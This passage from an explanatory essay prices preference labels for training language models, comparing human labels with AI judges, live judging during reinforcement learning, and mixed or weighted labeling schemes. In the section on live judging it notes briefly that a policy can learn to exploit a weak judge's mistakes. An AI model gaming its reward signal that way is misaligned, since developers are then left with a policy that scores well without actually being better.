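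Consistent errors are a bigger problem, because more labels don't reduce them. Take two judges whose single labels are equally noisy, with a variance of 1, but whose biases differ. The cheap judge has a bias of 0.10, and the expensive one has a bias of 0.05 and costs 80 times as much. For about $23, a developer can buy 100,000 cheap labels or 1,250 expensive ones. The average squared errors are

cheap: 0.10² + 1/100,000 = 0.0100

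expensive: 0.05² + 1/1,250 = 0.0033

In this example, the expensive judge has a third of the error with an eightieth of the labels. It becomes the better buy after about 130 labels, which cost around $2.40. The biases here are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. But preference datasets usually contain tens of thousands of pairs, enough for a judge's consistent mistakes to matter more than its random ones.

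### What the experiments would have cost

Tao and Li's comparison is the easiest to price because each source labeled 50,000 pairs for the same 1.3-billion-parameter policy. I based the costs on the 2023 estimates, assuming that conversations are about as long as Lee and colleagues' summary examples.

| Source of labels | Cost | Policy's gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | $33,500 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4 | $2,900 | 4.52 |
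| OPT 125M, after buying its training labels | $33,500 | 4.84 |
| OPT 125M, with training labels already available | Under $1 | 4.84 |

The small judge was the cheapest source of labels if someone else had already paid for its 50,000 training labels, and tied for the most expensive if not. GPT-4's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, and training on them gave a slightly lower score. The differences in score are small enough to be noise, so they don't justify paying for the more expensive labels.

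Human labels also added little for their cost in Lee and colleagues' summary experiment. Labeling all 92,000 pairs would have cost about $62,000 with people and, if PaLM 2 L cost as much as GPT-4, about $5,300 with AI. For the extra $56,000 or so, the policy's win rate over the SFT model was 73% instead of 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using XS instead of L lowered the win rate to 68% and could have saved at most $5,300. Lee and colleagues don't report what each size cost to run, so we can't tell whether the saving was worth the lower win rate.

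A self-hosted judge costs little to run on a fixed dataset. Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each of the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. Scoring all 300,000 answers with ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, would cost about $20 on the hardware assumed above, compared with about $130 for generating them. PairRM is about a twentieth of ArmoRM's size, but using it instead would save less than $20. In their comparison, policies trained on PairRM's labels typically scored 7 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained on ArmoRM's. ArmoRM's training data may explain some of that difference, but at these prices there's little reason to choose a judge for its small size.

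The policies trained with Tülu 3's five large judges had such similar average scores that the cheapest judge would have been the best buy. Results from different studies can't be combined into a single curve of quality against price, because gold reward, win rates and benchmark averages have different units. No study has trained policies with judges across the whole price range and measured them all the same way.

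### When the judge works during training

Lee and colleagues note that a very large judge needn't be too expensive if it labels a dataset once and isn't used during reinforcement learning. Using the judge during training costs more because it has to evaluate many more responses.

Labeling the 92,000 pairs in their summary dataset in both orders takes 184,000 readings. Their reinforcement learning made eight passes over roughly 117,000 posts, so a live judge on the same schedule would score about 935,000 summaries, which is about five times as many readings. Assuming 450 tokens per reading, the live judge would cost about $3,400 with Fable 5.2 and $42 with Haiku 5.5 if it gave each score immediately. If it first wrote 982 tokens of reasoning for each score, it would cost about $40,000 and $500.

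A smaller judge therefore saves the most money in live judging, but a weak judge also does the most damage there, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers who host their own judges face the same trade-off. Xu and colleagues used a third of their machines for a 27-billion-parameter judge. If the work is proportional to the judge's size, a judge a quarter as large would have freed about a quarter of all the machines, which is useful only if the policy turns out as good.

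### Mixing human and AI labels

Since human labels cost so much more, a natural compromise is to send only some pairs to people. An obvious choice is the pairs on which the judge is least certain. Suppose these make up 20% of the data, and that the judge is right on 55% of them and on 85% of the rest. Its overall signal is

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.58

If people label the uncertain pairs and are always right, the signal becomes

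0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.76

Each label is then worth about 1.7 times as much ((0.76 / 0.58)²). But with Fable 5.2 as the judge, the average price per label rises more than eightfold, from $0.018 to $0.15. As long as more pairs are available at a reasonable price, the money is better spent labeling them with AI.

Even this estimate overstates the benefit of the human labels. When a judge is uncertain about a pair, the two responses are often close in quality, so a wrong label does little harm, as in Tao and Li's data.

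Afzali and colleagues take the opposite approach and give uncertain pairs less influence instead of better labels. They multiply each pair's training loss by

weight = 2 × [σ(score gap) − ½]

where the score gap is the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. The idea came from a test on conversation data in which they trained policies on only the 30% of labels about which the judge was most confident. Those policies did better than policies trained on all the judge's labels or on human labels.

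With this weighting, they report, a policy trained with human labels for 20% of the data beat one trained by ordinary DPO with human labels for all of it. At $0.67 per label, that would cut the cost of human labeling from about $114,000 to $22,800. The two policies differed in training loss as well as label source, so the comparison doesn't show that the judge's labels were better than people's. Weighting costs nothing once the judge has scored the pairs, and discarding most pairs can also be cheap. If generating a pair and training on it costs $0.0015, keeping 30% of pairs raises the cost of each remaining pair to at most $0.005, less than a hundredth of the price of a human label.

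Adding AI labels to a full set of human ones may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and raters who compared the two policies directly showed no clear preference. They suggest, but didn't test, training a policy on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on its answers, or using far more AI labels than human ones.

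A small number of human labels may be most useful for checking the judge. For $670, a developer can have people label 1,000 randomly chosen pairs and measure the judge's agreement rate to within about 3 percentage points. The same labels can reveal consistent mistakes, such as a preference for long answers that people don't share. The judge's confidence can't reveal these mistakes, because a biased judge may be most confident where it is wrong.
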